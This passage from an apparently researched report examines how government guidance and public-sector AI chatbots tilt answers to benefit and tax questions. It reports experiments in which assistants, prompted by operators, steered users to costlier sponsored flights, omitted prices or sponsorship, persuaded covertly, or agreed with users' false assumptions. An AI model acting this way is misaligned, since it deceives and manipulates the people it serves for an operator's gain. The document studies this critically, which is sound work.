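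### Widows and widowers who claimed too much at once

The effect of an omission is easier to measure in dollars, because some people lose money by not knowing a rule and get nothing in exchange. American widows and widowers are often in this position. A widow may qualify for both a survivor's benefit based on her late husband's earnings and a retirement pension based on her own. The Social Security Administration pays only the larger of the two, so if her survivor's benefit is $1,000 a month and her own pension is $800, she gets $1,000.

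She would also get 1,000 dollars if she claimed only the survivor's benefit, and her own pension would keep growing until she turned 70. She could then switch to her own pension if it had become larger. If she claimed both at once, she would receive no extra money and would lock in her own pension at the lower rate. This happens by default, because an application for one benefit counts as an application for both unless she restricts it. Hardly anyone would guess this without help, so the agency's duty to explain the advantages and disadvantages of filing is very important here.

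The Social Security Administration's Office of the Inspector General (SSA OIG), its internal watchdog, checked whether staff gave this advice. SSA OIG's *Higher Benefits for Dually Entitled Widow(er)s* (2018) identified 13,564 people who had started both benefits in the same month before they turned 70, and sampled 50 at random. Forty-one would have had a higher monthly income from 70 if they had delayed claiming their own pension. Five of the other nine had a good reason to claim early, because a spouse or child could then draw benefits on their record. Three would have gained nothing by waiting, and one had waited.

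The auditors found no evidence in any of the 41 files that staff had told the person about the option. Thirty-four of these people had already reached 70 and had missed out on a total of $485,911, or about $14,300 each. From this the auditors estimated that the agency had underpaid 9,224 people by about $131.8 million. The estimate is imprecise because they had looked at only 50 cases, and its 90% confidence interval runs from $92.5 million to $171.2 million. They expected another 1,899 people still under 70 to lose a combined $9.8 million a year once they reached that age.

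One widow in the sample applied in January 2011. The agency awarded her both a survivor's benefit of 1,403 dollars a month and her own pension of 1,140 dollars a month, but paid her 1,403 in total. She turned 70 in August 2015. Between then and September 2017 she received 39,708 dollars, but she would have received 52,708 if she had waited to claim her own pension. The missing advice cost her 13,000 dollars in those 26 months, and she would keep losing about 500 dollars a month for life.

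The man choosing between 62 and 66 gains from claiming early if he dies young. This widow would have received the same 1,403 dollars a month before 70 either way, so claiming her own pension early could not have left her better off at any age.

By claiming early, she also lost a later chance to find out. Every year the agency looks for widows and widowers who could switch to a higher pension of their own and sends them up to three notices, at full retirement age, at 70 and about a year later. The search covers only people who have not yet claimed that pension, so it no longer included her once she had claimed both benefits.

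### What a missing record can prove

The agency accepted all of the Inspector General's recommendations, and in June 2018 it reminded staff to discuss the option of waiting and to record what the claimant decided. In SSA OIG's follow-up audit, *Widow(er) Beneficiaries Potentially Eligible for Higher Monthly Benefit Amounts* (March 2026), auditors reviewed 120 cases, 50 of which concerned the choice between claiming and waiting. In 37 of those 50, staff had left no record of discussing that choice with the claimant.

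The remaining 70 cases involved a special calculation for people whose spouse died before turning 62. In 11 of them, staff had used the wrong year and paid too little, which is an error rather than an omission. The auditors projected $50.4 million in underpayments from these errors. The Inspector General's news release, *SSA Needs to Take Steps to Ensure Widow(er)s Are Appropriately Paid* (2026), combines both kinds of case in its headline figure of 41%. A reader who sees only that figure could easily conclude that the agency had paid 41% of these people the wrong amount, when most of the cases behind it merely lack a record.

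For the people without a record, the auditors projected 113.8 million dollars in additional benefits if they had waited. This figure combines about 108.5 million dollars that an estimated 4,347 people over 70 had already missed with 5.2 million dollars *a year* that another 1,020 people stand to miss after they turn 70. Adding it to the 131.8 million dollars from 2018 could count some people twice, because the two populations may overlap.

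The more important difference between the audits is that the auditors wrote in 2018 that the agency had "underpaid" people, but in 2026 they wrote that they "do not assert" that staff had failed to inform applicants properly, and warned readers not to infer it.

Their caution is justified. To show that an omission cost a widow money, someone would have to prove that nobody told her she could wait and that she would have waited if she had known. A proper record would help with both, because staff must note that the claimant understood the disadvantages and wanted to file anyway. When the note is missing, nobody can tell from the file whether the official explained everything and forgot to write it down or never raised the subject.

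In 15 of the 37 cases, the agency awarded a retirement pension even though the application contained a statement that the person did not want to claim one. It seems unlikely that all 15 changed their minds after a full explanation. But they may have known that they could wait, in which case the advice was fine and staff made the mistake when processing the claim. In one of the auditors' examples, a widow applied in October 2018 with a statement in her file that she preferred the survivor's benefit alone. The agency paid her both benefits, a total of 1,826 dollars a month. Had it followed the statement, she could have received the same amount until 70 and then switched to a pension of 2,757 dollars.

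The agency will not reopen any of the 37 claims. Its Office of Law and Policy argues that the lack of a record does not show that the discussion never took place, or that the decision was wrong. That is logically correct, but the agency was responsible for keeping the record, and the widow bears any loss when it is missing. By January 2026, the agency had still not added any of the system improvements it said it would look into after 2018. It has now agreed to create alerts that remind staff to discuss the options and document the conversation.

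### Letters that led more people to claim

Agencies can also change their wording to make people more likely to get what the law gives them. The best-known test concerns the earned income tax credit, which the IRS pays to working people on low incomes. For the 2009 tax year, it was worth up to 457 dollars to a childless person and up to 5,657 dollars to a family with three or more children. About a quarter of those entitled to the credit do not claim it. A typical non-claimant misses out on 1,096 dollars, or roughly 33 days' earnings.

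The IRS sends a reminder to people who file a tax return and appear to qualify for the Earned Income Tax Credit but have not claimed it. For 2009, 41% of the Californians who got one responded. Bhargava and Manoli (2015), in *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits*, worked with the IRS to send a second mailing to 35,050 people in the state who had ignored the first. Each envelope held a notice, an eligibility worksheet and a stamped return envelope. To claim the credit, people only had to sign the worksheet and send it back. The researchers randomly varied the notice, the worksheet and the outer envelope.

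| Mailing | Share who responded |
|---|---|
| Dense two-sided notice with a longer worksheet | 14% |
| Simple one-sided notice with a short worksheet | 23% |
| Simple notice with the maximum credit in its headline, and a short worksheet | 31% |

The simple notice had larger type and a clear headline, and it did not repeat the eligibility rules already in the worksheet. The longer worksheet added questions about conditions that recipients had already met, according to tax records. Those questions could not screen anyone out, but they lowered the response rate by four percentage points.

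Several well-meant additions did no good. Promising that nobody would be penalised for an honest mistake had no measurable effect, and neither did printing "Good News for You" on the envelope. A flyer that explained the credit in more detail lowered the response by four points. Telling people that four out of five usually claim their refund also lowered the response, although the researchers had included this message to reduce any embarrassment about claiming. It is much like the "most people in your position" in the invented reply about the overpayment. An agency that wants to know which way its wording pushes people will have to test it, since even specialists can guess wrong.

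Exaggerating the benefit did not help either. Among people with children, a headline offering up to 3,043 dollars raised the response by 13 points, while one offering up to 5,657 dollars raised it by only six. The larger figure was the correct maximum for bigger families, but it was also shown to some families with one or two children, for whom it was misleading.

To find out why the letters worked, Bhargava and Manoli showed versions of them to 2,800 people in an online survey. Readers of the dense notice paid less attention, and the share who correctly answered a question about its content was 18 points lower. The longer worksheet made people think they were less likely to qualify. People who saw the figure of 457 dollars rated their chances of qualifying 24 points higher. Much of the improvement therefore seems to have come from people realising that the letter applied to them. This matters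 for the duty to answer completely, because a reply that contains every rule can leave its reader less informed than a shorter one.

Recipients claimed about $4 million of the $26 million they were owed. Simplification helped the lowest earners most. The IRS turned down only about 1% of those who received the mailings, so the redesign did not lead many ineligible people to file claims.

The people in this experiment were not typical, because they had already passed up two chances to claim, their average credit was much smaller than that of claimants in general, and all of them had filed a tax return, which most non-claimants do not do. Bhargava and Manoli estimate that sending the best letters to everyone who files but does not claim would reduce the unclaimed share from 25% to 22%, worth about $503 million a year. According to J-PAL's *Improving Take-Up of Tax Benefits in the United States*,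 a summary by a poverty research centre, 16% of the people in the experiment had claimed the credit the year before it and nearly 25% claimed the year after. Everyone received one of the mailings, so there is no untreated group to show how much of that rise would have happened anyway.

People who do not file at all are harder to reach by letter. *Tax Filing and Take-Up* (2022) reports another large experiment, in which the IRS wrote to people about free help with their tax returns. The letters increased filing only modestly, although many of the new filers claimed the credit.

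Whether an agency should deliberately push people towards a choice is a separate question. It is easy to answer for the tax credit, because a person who qualifies gains money by returning the worksheet and gives up almost nothing. The pension is harder, because a push that helps a healthy woman with savings could hurt a seriously ill man, and an official who sends both the same letter cannot tell which reader is which.

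## How does an AI assistant come to tilt its answers?

The people who wrote the pension explanations and the tax letters could read the finished text before it went out. No official reads a generative assistant's reply before the citizen does, and the reply depends on choices that several people made earlier. Officials wrote the guidance on overpayments, a team decided which pages the assistant may use, and someone set the search weights and drafted the model's standing instructions. Following the woman's question, "What can I do about this letter?", through the system helps show where a slant can enter.

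Researchers have found some of these mechanisms in government tools and others only in experiments on shopping and travel. The rest are inferred from how the software works.

| Where a tilt can enter | What could happen to her question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Simplifying the law | The guidance says "you must repay" and drops the exceptions | Shown in government tools |
| Choosing the documents | The model sees only the agency's own account of the rules | Gaps shown in a government tool; a lean in disputed law inferred |
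| Searching and ranking | The page on reviews arrives last or not at all | Narrow sorting shown in a government tool; effect of ranking inferred |
| The operator's instructions | The reply is short and favours what suits the agency | Pressure for brevity shown in government; favouring the operator shown only elsewhere |
| The model's own habits | The reply accepts that she owes the money, or changes with her apparent income | Shown only elsewhere; effect of language or dialect inferred |
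| Redirection | An online form turns her away before she reaches an official | Screening shown in government; harm inferred |

### Law that only looks simple

A tilt can begin years before the woman asks anything, when an official turns the law on overpayments into a short web page. *Simplexity in Automated Legal Guidance* (Blank and Osofsky, 2025) reports on five years of research into the automated tools that American federal agencies use to explain the law. The two law professors use "simplexity" to mean presenting complex law as simple without showing its complexity or changing it. Exceptions that an agency leaves off its page still apply to the people who read it, because the agency has not abolished them as a parliament could.

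The clearest examples come from the Interactive Tax Assistant, which the IRS opened to the public in 2010. *Automated Agencies* (Blank and Osofsky, 2023) describes how the user picks a topic, clicks through questions with fixed replies, and reaches a screen headed "Answers". The tool covered 55 topics in January 2021 and had more than five million visits in 2020, about twice the usual number. Like Kela's chatbot, it is rule-based, so any slant is in wording that officials approved.

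In one of the professors' examples, the tool's answer favours the government. A university offers a high-school swimmer an athletic scholarship. She keeps it as long as she is eligible to compete, which includes meeting health and fitness requirements, and she may have to appear at fundraising events. Her parents ask the tool whether the scholarship is taxable. It asks how much of the scholarship is payment for services she must perform to receive it. They think of the swim meets and the fundraising and choose "All". After a few more questions, the tool states that the scholarship is taxable.

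But under a 1977 IRS ruling, an athletic scholarship is tax-free as long as the university would not cancel it if the student could not take part, for instance because of an injury. The tool never asks about cancellation, so the parents might report income that the law exempts. The offer letter seems to tie the money to the swimmer's health, which could put her outside the ruling, but the family still doesn't learn that the tax depends on the cancellation terms.

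In another example, the tool's answer favours the taxpayer, at least at first. A car salesman plans to take an MBA so that he can become a manager at his dealership, and wants to know whether he can deduct the tuition. The tool asks whether he needs the degree to meet the minimum educational requirements of his trade. He clicks "no" and answers a few more questions, and the tool tells him the tuition is deductible. But the IRS has often challenged such deductions, and the courts have ruled both ways. The result can depend on his reasons for studying, which a few yes-or-no questions do not reveal. If the IRS audits him, it is not bound by the tool's answer.

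Both answers leave out something the law depends on. The omission tilts each answer by turning an open question into a firm "taxable" or "deductible". Blank and Osofsky found other answers that seemed to favour taxpayers, on artificial teeth, lead paint removal and work clothes, and others that went against them, on certain medical expenses and charitable gifts. This mix makes it unlikely that the IRS set out to collect more tax through the tool. The professors picked their examples to illustrate a problem, so the examples don't show how often it occurs or which direction is more common.

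American federal agencies also have a legal reason to shorten text, because the Plain Writing Act of 2010 requires them to write to the public clearly and concisely. Shortening worked well in the tax credit letters, where the enclosed worksheet still contained the rules. But the scholarship question omits a condition that the parents will find nowhere else in the tool.

In the overpayment case, an official might shorten "you must repay unless a review finds that the decision was wrong" to "you must repay". An assistant that repeated the shortened version would be faithful to its source.

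### The agency's own account of the rules

GOV.UK Chat answers only from guidance on GOV.UK. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, reports in *Government's AI chatbot now available for tax queries* (2026) that the assistant uses the public guidance of HMRC, the British tax authority, but not HMRC's manuals, which explain the rules in far more detail. ICAEW warns that the assistant may therefore be unsuitable for more complex questions. The assistant also doesn't draw on court judgments, or on objections from tax advisers and charities who think HMRC has misread the law, because these are not guidance.

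Relying on guidance alone does little harm where the law is settled. Where the law is disputed, the guidance gives the agency's reading, and a model instructed to use only the guidance will present that reading as the law. Some American officials told Blank and Osofsky that they valued automated tools partly because the tools let an agency state its view of the law clearly. An agency is entitled to its view, but a citizen who asks what the law is may want to know that a court has taken a different one. The conclusion that GOV.UK Chat leans towards HMRC on disputed points is an inference from its choice of sources, not a test result.

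Firmer evidence shows that public guidance can omit things officials know. U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) launched a chatbot called Emma in December 2015. Emma matches a typed question to a topic, then shows a prepared text and opens a web page. Blank and Osofsky imagine a U.S. permanent resident with a weak immune system who spent the pandemic at a family cabin in Canada. She asks whether a permanent resident can leave the country for more than a year. Emma replies that an absence of less than a year usually does not affect her status, which implies that a longer one might. The page that opens recommends applying for a re-entry permit before leaving, which doesn't help her because she has already left.

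At the time, a spokesman for Customs and Border Protection, whose officers decide at the border, told a reporter that they took the pandemic into account and judged each case individually. Emma's reply mentioned none of this, so a reader might never have tried to go home. A lawyer would have explained both the rule and the officers' discretion, but Blank and Osofsky acknowledge that the omission is hard for a chatbot to avoid, since mentioning leniency could tempt people to rely on it.

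The same could happen to the woman with the letter. Suppose the benefits agency's staff manual lets officials write off a debt if repaying it would leave someone unable to pay the rent, but the public website does not mention this. The assistant will then leave it out of its reply, however carefully it searches.

Adding more documents would not by itself make the answers neutral, because someone would have to decide how much weight to give a court judgment relative to the agency's page, and whether to include a charity's leaflet at all. The agency would make those choices too, unless somebody outside it took part.

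### What the search brings back

Even if the agency's website covers all three options, the model works from only a few passages. The Government Digital Service says it is still developing the part of GOV.UK Chat that searches for passages by meaning. It reports that this search copes well with different phrasings of a question, "though some edge cases remain". If the woman writes that the agency "wants money back" and the page on reviews uses only the phrase "challenging a decision", the search could rank that page below five pages about paying.

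The weights for different kinds of document carry a similar risk. If a system gives step-by-step guides more weight than legal notices, and appeal rights tend to appear in the notices, those rights will rank lower in the results for every benefit, even though whoever set the weights was not expressing an opinion about reviews. This is a guess about how such a system could fail, and nothing published about GOV.UK Chat shows that it has.

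In one documented case, the right page existed but the person asking Emma did not see it. A permanent resident wants to spend eight months abroad caring for a sick relative, and asks whether permanent residents can leave the United States for that long. Emma replies that a trip of under a year usually does not affect permanent resident status. That is true, but an absence of more than six months can interrupt the five years of continuous residence that the woman needs to become a citizen, unless she can persuade the agency otherwise. Emma had filed her question under permanent residence, and citizenship is a separate topic.

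The warning was on the agency's website, but to reach it she would have had to click a link about physical presence requirements for naturalisation and then read a further page that opened beneath the chat. It was also under a tab about trips of more than one year, which someone planning eight months away has no reason to open. Blank and Osofsky remark that an attorney might have considered the possible immigration consequences more broadly, including those she had not asked about.

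Order may matter as well as selection. *LLM Biases* (2026) analyses recommendation systems built on transformers, the design that underlies today's language models, and treats positional bias and popularity bias as known weaknesses. A model with positional bias gives an item more or less weight because of its place in a list, and one with popularity bias favours whatever is already common. These biases could tilt an assistant towards suggesting instalments, which are probably the most common response to an overpayment letter, and pages about them may well come first in the assistant's sources. That either bias changes a public assistant's answers is still an inference.

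A newer risk comes from assistants that use web pages on someone's behalf. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested six leading models from three companies as agents that read a screen and click on it. The pages contained nudges originally developed for people, some that work automatically and some that prompt reflection, and the agents were highly susceptible. Giving a model more time to reason changed which kind of nudge worked best on it but did not make it immune. The Government Digital Service is experimenting with agents, and America.gov is to accept forms from 2027. If an assistant ever handles the woman's overpayment, the large button labelled "Set up my payment plan" might influence the software as well as her.

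### What the operator asks for

Every generative assistant runs on a system prompt, standing instructions that the operator writes and the user normally does not see. Agencies have said a good deal about what they want from their tools, including fewer calls to their helplines. USCIS launched Emma when its call centres were taking more than a million calls a month, hoping that the chatbot would relieve them. It later acknowledged that the calls had not fallen much. ICAEW notes a similar hope behind GOV.UK Chat, along with concern about what will happen to the helplines.

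Agencies also want short replies. In autumn 2021 Blank and Osofsky interviewed officials responsible for the most developed federal tools. One said tests had shown that "people don't read", so the agency aimed for a "super concise" answer with a link to the details. Another had watched users ask a follow-up question that the previous answer had already covered. These observations are sensible, but the agencies mostly checked whether people found the tools easy to use and did much less to check whether the short answers still matched the law.

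None of these officials wanted a chatbot to favour the agency, but instructions to keep answers short and reduce calls can still have that effect. A reply limited to 60 words has room for two ways to pay, but perhaps not for a review, its deadline and its risks. A review also tends to create work, whereas a payment plan ends the conversation. And an assistant that must not discuss personal cases cannot tell her that her payslips don't match the agency's figures, which is her best reason to ask for a review. The interviews concerned older tools with prepared texts, so it is an inference that these instructions push answers towards repayment.

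The best evidence on how operators' interests affect generative assistants' answers comes from commerce. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, gave 23 models from seven families the role of a flight-booking assistant. In the system prompt, they suggested but did not require that the model prioritize certain airlines whose tickets earned the company a commission. The model then had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer. They chose the sponsored airlines at random so that a model's preference for a particular brand could not explain the results.

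Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Claude 4.5 Opus did so in 28% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Grok 4.1 Fast in 83%. Companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

In a second experiment, the customer asked to book a particular flight that had no sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. The researchers found no false statements about price, duration or stopovers. The difference was in tone, which another model, GPT-4o, classified. When Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned the sponsored flight, it described it more favourably than the requested one about 95% of the time, while Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did. Because the sponsored airlines were chosen at random, an impartial adviser would have preferred the sponsored flight at most half the time. An examiner who checked only the facts would have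 passed these replies, as with the tilted answer about the overpayment.

In replies that mentioned the sponsored flight, the models also left out its price 21% of the time and the sponsorship 65% of the time, on average. In another test, the sponsor was a predatory lender, and GPT-5.1 recommended its loans 71% of the time to users whose question made a loan relevant.

To find out what drives such recommendations, Wu and colleagues varied the customer's wealth from 400 to 200,000 dollars and the commission from 1% to 20% of the fare. They then fitted this equation to each model's choices:

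log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α − β × (extra price ÷ customer's wealth) + γ × (commission in dollars)

α is the model's basic tendency to recommend the sponsored flight, β measures how much the customer's cost reduces that tendency, and γ measures how much the company's income increases it. The tendency was moderate to high in almost all the models. Most also responded to the customer's cost, but their response to the size of the commission was less consistent. One reason may be that a model which already recommends the sponsored flight almost every time has little room to do so more often. Still, it seems that a hint about what the operator prefers can matter more than how much the operator gains. A line in an agency's system prompt such as "encourage people to settle their debts online" might be enough to tilt the answers, even if the prompt didn't mention the 900 euros.

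A system prompt that tells an assistant to serve the citizen is weak evidence that its replies are neutral. Wu and colleagues tested a similar instruction, telling models to act only in the customer's interest. Many models then recommended the sponsored flight less often, but a good number kept recommending it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often, and their rates were often above 90%.

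### How far a chatbot can move people

A slanted reply does little damage if people ignore it. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,012 people who often read e-books. Each participant chose a book from a real Kindle catalogue and could keep it or swap it for one dollar. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models (Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 235b).

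| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first and described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

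The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were promoted, with zero for anyone who noticed no promotion. If participants had chosen at random, 20% would have picked a sponsored book. The five models did not differ significantly.

Moving the sponsored books to the front of the chatbot's list made little difference compared with the search page, while a chatbot that argued for them nearly tripled their share. In the pension experiment, by contrast, the order of the arguments shifted people's plans by 18 months. Perhaps order matters less when people can judge each item by its description, as they can with books, than when they are still forming a view of what to do.

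The labels had disappointingly little effect. People who knew from the start that the chatbot would promote certain books chose them almost as often as people who weren't told, and the small difference could have been chance. Few people regretted their choice. After the researchers revealed which books had sponsors, the share of people in the persuasion groups who preferred their book to the dollar fell from roughly a third by about five percentage points.

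A participant who picks the sponsored thriller as a free book loses almost nothing, and might have resisted more if deciding whether to contest a debt with 900 euros at stake. But readers know their own taste in books, while most benefit claimants do not know the law on reviews and have less basis for questioning the chatbot's opinion. These chatbots were also explicitly told to persuade, so the experiments show what such models can do when an operator wants them to. A public assistant without that instruction would presumably have a much smaller effect.

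Neither Salvi and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues asked about benefits, taxes or legal rights, and their results depend on an operator with something to sell. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) argues that a general-purpose assistant comparing several brands may have no reason to favour one merchant. It can show the alternatives, or tell a customer that nothing on offer meets their needs. By the same reasoning, a library's or advice charity's assistant would have no stake in whether the woman repays, while the benefits agency does have a stake, although it may never act on it.

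### Agreeing with the person who asks

Some tilts don't come from the operator. A model may go along with whatever the user has assumed. Suppose the woman writes, "I have to pay back 900 euros. How do I set up instalments?" A reply that explains the instalments is accurate, but it also confirms her assumption that she owes the money, which may be wrong. If she had written, "The agency made a mistake, so I can ignore this letter, can't I?", a model that agreed with her might cause her to miss the 30-day deadline.

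*XYEval* (2026) examines this weakness in AI agents, which, in the words of its subtitle, "say yes to bad advice". The name comes from what programmers call the XY problem, in which someone with problem X wrongly decides that Y is the solution and asks only about Y. The benchmark also covers suggestions that rest on false beliefs, and users who repeat a bad demand after the agent has objected. Its subjects include refunds and cancellations, which are closer to a benefits office's work than flights or novels are, but are still customer service rather than public advice.

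The benchmark includes two instructions meant to make agents more robust. The first is to work out what the user is really trying to achieve before accepting the proposed solution. That resembles the duty of a German benefits official to look beyond the question, and it would help the woman. The second is to hold firm against a persistent user who demands, for example, an unearned refund or an unnecessary transfer to a human. This may be reasonable in a shop, but it could make matters worse in a public assistant, because a citizen who keeps insisting that the agency is wrong may be right, and may need to talk to a human. So an agency that corrects its assistant for agreeing too readily must take care not to make it always side with the agency.

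### Different people, different answers

A generative assistant can also change its answers based on signs of who is asking. Wu and colleagues tested this by giving models details that hinted at the customer's social position, such as an occupation. On average, the models recommended the expensive sponsored flight 64.1% of the time to apparently well-off customers and 48.6% of the time to apparently disadvantaged ones. The gap was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 but only two for Claude 4.5 Opus.

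Poorer customers heard about the cheaper flight more often, but they did not fare better in every test. When customers had already chosen a flight without a sponsor, Llama 4 Maverick in its reasoning mode interrupted disadvantaged customers with a sponsored alternative 53% of the time and privileged ones only 31% of the time. Qwen-3 Next showed almost the same difference. Extra reasoning did not make treatment more equal either. It raised the rate of sponsored recommendations to privileged customers by about 17 points and tended to lower the rate for disadvantaged customers, though that decrease could have been chance. An agency that tested its assistant with only one kind of customer could easily miss these differences.

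A model advising on benefits might reasonably infer that a cleaner with three children needs instalments and that an accountant wants to dispute the figures. If it then told only the accountant about reviews, both answers would seem suitable, but the cleaner would lose a right that the law gives to everyone. This would breach the duty of equal treatment even if the model had tailored its answers to be helpful. This example is an inference, because the experiments varied occupation and income in a booking conversation.

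The evidence on language is thinner. Wu and colleagues did not test dialects or languages other than English. USCIS reported a "success rate" for Emma of 93% in English and 90% in Spanish in 2020, which suggests that Spanish speakers went without an answer slightly more often. These rates don't measure whether the answers they did get leaned differently. A difference could also arise earlier, if someone's spelling or vocabulary led the search to other pages.

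Some governments want answers to vary from person to person. Finland's finance ministry, which drafted the proposed changes to the rules on automated advice, expects automation to give people advice better suited to their situation. In its response to the draft, *Lausunto luonnoksesta hallituksen esitykseksi digipalvelulain 6a §:n muuttamisesta* (2026), the University of Helsinki Legal Tech Lab doubts that an authority can do this without profiling people, which means using their personal data to assess things such as their finances, health or behaviour. Tailoring that connected the assistant to the woman's payslips would help her. It would also give the model many more clues about who she is, and somebody would have to decide which of them may affect the answer.

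### Sending people somewhere else

Many assistants refer people to a human adviser or another service, and whoever designs that referral can also steer users. GOV.UK Chat separates requests for advice from ordinary questions and offers the user an alternative. This protects people from careless advice, provided the alternative can help them. A link to a repayment page would be a poor substitute for a person who can read the user's file.

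In the flight study's companion test, Wu and colleagues looked for a commercial version of this. They set models up as study assistants, gave them maths problems that most could easily solve, and encouraged them to promote paid homework services to users who needed them. None of the models withheld help to send the student to a sponsor, but most solved the problem and then promoted a service the student no longer needed.

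Public bodies go further when they make citizens answer questions about their situation, on a web page or in an app, before letting them contact an official, use a service or get further advice. In *Complete the Test First* (2025), Tarkkala, Koulu and colleagues used legal sources and interviews to study these screening tests in Finland. The tests may direct someone to the right place faster than a switchboard would. Tarkkala and colleagues warn that they can also become harmful gatekeeping, and that lawmakers and researchers have concentrated on automated decisions and paid little attention to advice and first contact.

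The University of Helsinki Legal Tech Lab, which Koulu directs, sees the same danger in wider use of automated advice. It warns that people may be turned away from public services they are entitled to and left with more responsibility for sorting out their own affairs. It also notes that Finland's Chancellor of Justice, who oversees the legality of official action, had found problems with Omaolo, an online symptom checker. Its users could not always tell whether they were dealing with a public or a private body.

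These sources establish that screening exists and explain why it is risky, but they do not count the people whom a test wrongly turned away. Such people are hard to count because someone who gives up at the third question may leave no application behind. The Helsinki lawyers point out that many of the legal protections in Finnish administration apply to decisions. A screen that ends with "you do not need to contact us" may not look like a decision. For the woman with the letter, the form might ask only whether she would like to pay now or in instalments. She would have to choose one to continue, and there would be no box for saying that she thinks the agency is wrong.

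## What have deployed government chatbots told people?

People who test government chatbots have mostly checked whether the answers are right, and have paid little attention to whether they favor one side. The fullest public evidence comes from tests of three chatbots. In Britain, GOV.UK Chat's own team and a group of tax specialists tested it. In Canada, the national auditor tested the tax agency's chatbot, Charlie. Journalists tested MyCity, which New York City ran for business owners until early 2026. Where the testers published individual answers, readers can ask who would have gained if someone had acted on them.

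### Britain: answers to part of the question

In the first of two public pilots of GOV.UK Chat, 10,136 people put 23,838 questions to a web version. In the second, 641 people had the assistant in a test version of the government's app and asked 2,670 questions in four weeks. The Government Digital Service scored only some of the answers. Its staff reviewed 1,084 question-and-answer pairs from the web pilot by hand, and later reviewed the answers to 1,338 in-scope questions from the app. It uses both subject experts and automated tools to score answers.

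Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% in the latest. The team credits its data scientists and better language models. It also says the assistant outscored widely used consumer AI assistants on government questions, but it did not give the other tools' scores.

The 90% accuracy figure is stricter than it looks, because assessors call an answer accurate only if it meets all the standards for content published on GOV.UK. They often mark an answer as inaccurate because it addresses only part of the question. This is a sensible way to mark, but it groups false answers with incomplete ones in the remaining 10%, so the total does not show how many people received each kind.

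Some people received no answer. In the web pilot, the assistant sometimes could not handle a question with confidence because of how the user phrased it. The team then had it ask clarifying questions, and it now answers 88% of questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure covers only answered questions, about 79% of in-scope questions get an accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90 = 0.79).

In a survey of app users, 73% found the tool useful and 64% were satisfied, though these percentages appear to come from only 45 responses. Satisfaction ratings are also a poor way to detect omissions, because users rarely notice them. After the quiet release in March 2026, the Government Digital Service reported that performance had stayed at the level of the recent pilot.

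### A misleading first line

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which works on behalf of taxpayers who cannot easily afford an adviser, asked the assistant a series of common tax questions in May 2026. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes three of the replies in detail. The assistant answered one of these questions well. When asked whether someone with £5,000 of bank interest had to file a tax return, it gave the correct £10,000 threshold for savings income, warned that other circumstances could still require a return, and explained how the tax authority collects tax from people who do not file.

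In another answer, the assistant wrongly told LITRG that a person who gave a house to their sister would owe no capital gains tax. British law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value. Somebody who bought a second home for £150,000 and gives it to their sister when it is worth £250,000 can owe tax on the gain, even though the sister paid nothing.

The third reply is harder to classify. Older people in Britain can get a winter fuel payment towards their heating bills, but those with a total taxable income above £35,000 have to give it back. LITRG asked whether someone with a pension of £33,000 had to return the money, without mentioning any other income. The assistant began, "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment." Further down, it suggested checking whether the person's income was over the threshold and linked to the right guidance.

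The opening is true for a pensioner with no other income. But if she also makes £2,500 a year in taxable profit from letting a room, her total is £35,500, so she has to repay and the first line is wrong for her. LITRG worries that people will read that line and stop. An assessor reading the whole reply might well pass it, because it includes the condition. The assistant could have avoided the problem by starting with the condition: "Not if your total taxable income is £35,000 or less."

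Among LITRG's examples, this answer comes closest to being tilted. It contains what the reader needs, but in an order that favours one conclusion. The most likely explanation is that the model's answer relied on the question's unstated assumption that a pension is a person's whole income. Nothing suggests that anyone wanted to mislead pensioners, and the tax authority has no obvious reason to do so.

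LITRG's tests suggested that the chatbot was less than 90% accurate on tax, but LITRG published no score and noted that its sample was much smaller than the government's. Both results could be right, because the official figure covers every topic and tax may be one of the harder ones. *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), published in the trade magazine Tax Adviser on 21 July and written by the same LITRG technical officer, repeats these findings and adds no new tests. To deal with such errors, the Government Digital Service relies on its standing reminder to check answers at the source.

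Both faulty replies told people they owed nothing. Such an error favours the taxpayer at first but may hurt her later, when she gets a bill with a penalty. The car salesman in Blank and Osofsky's work on simplexity was in the same position after the American tax tool told him he could deduct his tuition. LITRG chose the two replies as illustrations, and they are far too few to show that GOV.UK Chat usually errs in this direction.

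### Canada: six questions for Charlie

The Canada Revenue Agency (CRA) launched Charlie in February 2020 to answer general questions about filing taxes. It was a rule-based chatbot (CFJC Today, *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI*, 2025), so officials were responsible for its wording. The agency spent more than 18 million Canadian dollars on it from 2018–19 onwards, mostly on salaries (Nardi, *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot*, 2025). People asked it over 18 million questions in nearly six years.

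In October 2025 the Auditor General of Canada, Karen Hogan, published *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres*, an audit of the agency's call centres. Her staff had called the centres 167 times between February and May with general questions about tax and benefits. They also put six questions to Charlie and to other AI tools publicly available on the web. The audit gives the results for the call-centre staff. A member of parliament read out the chatbots' results at a hearing, recorded in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #10 for Public Accounts in the 45th Parliament*.

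| Who answered | Accurate answers |
|---|---|
| Call centre staff, individual taxes | 17% |
| Call centre staff, benefits | 56% |
| Call centre staff, business taxes | 54% |
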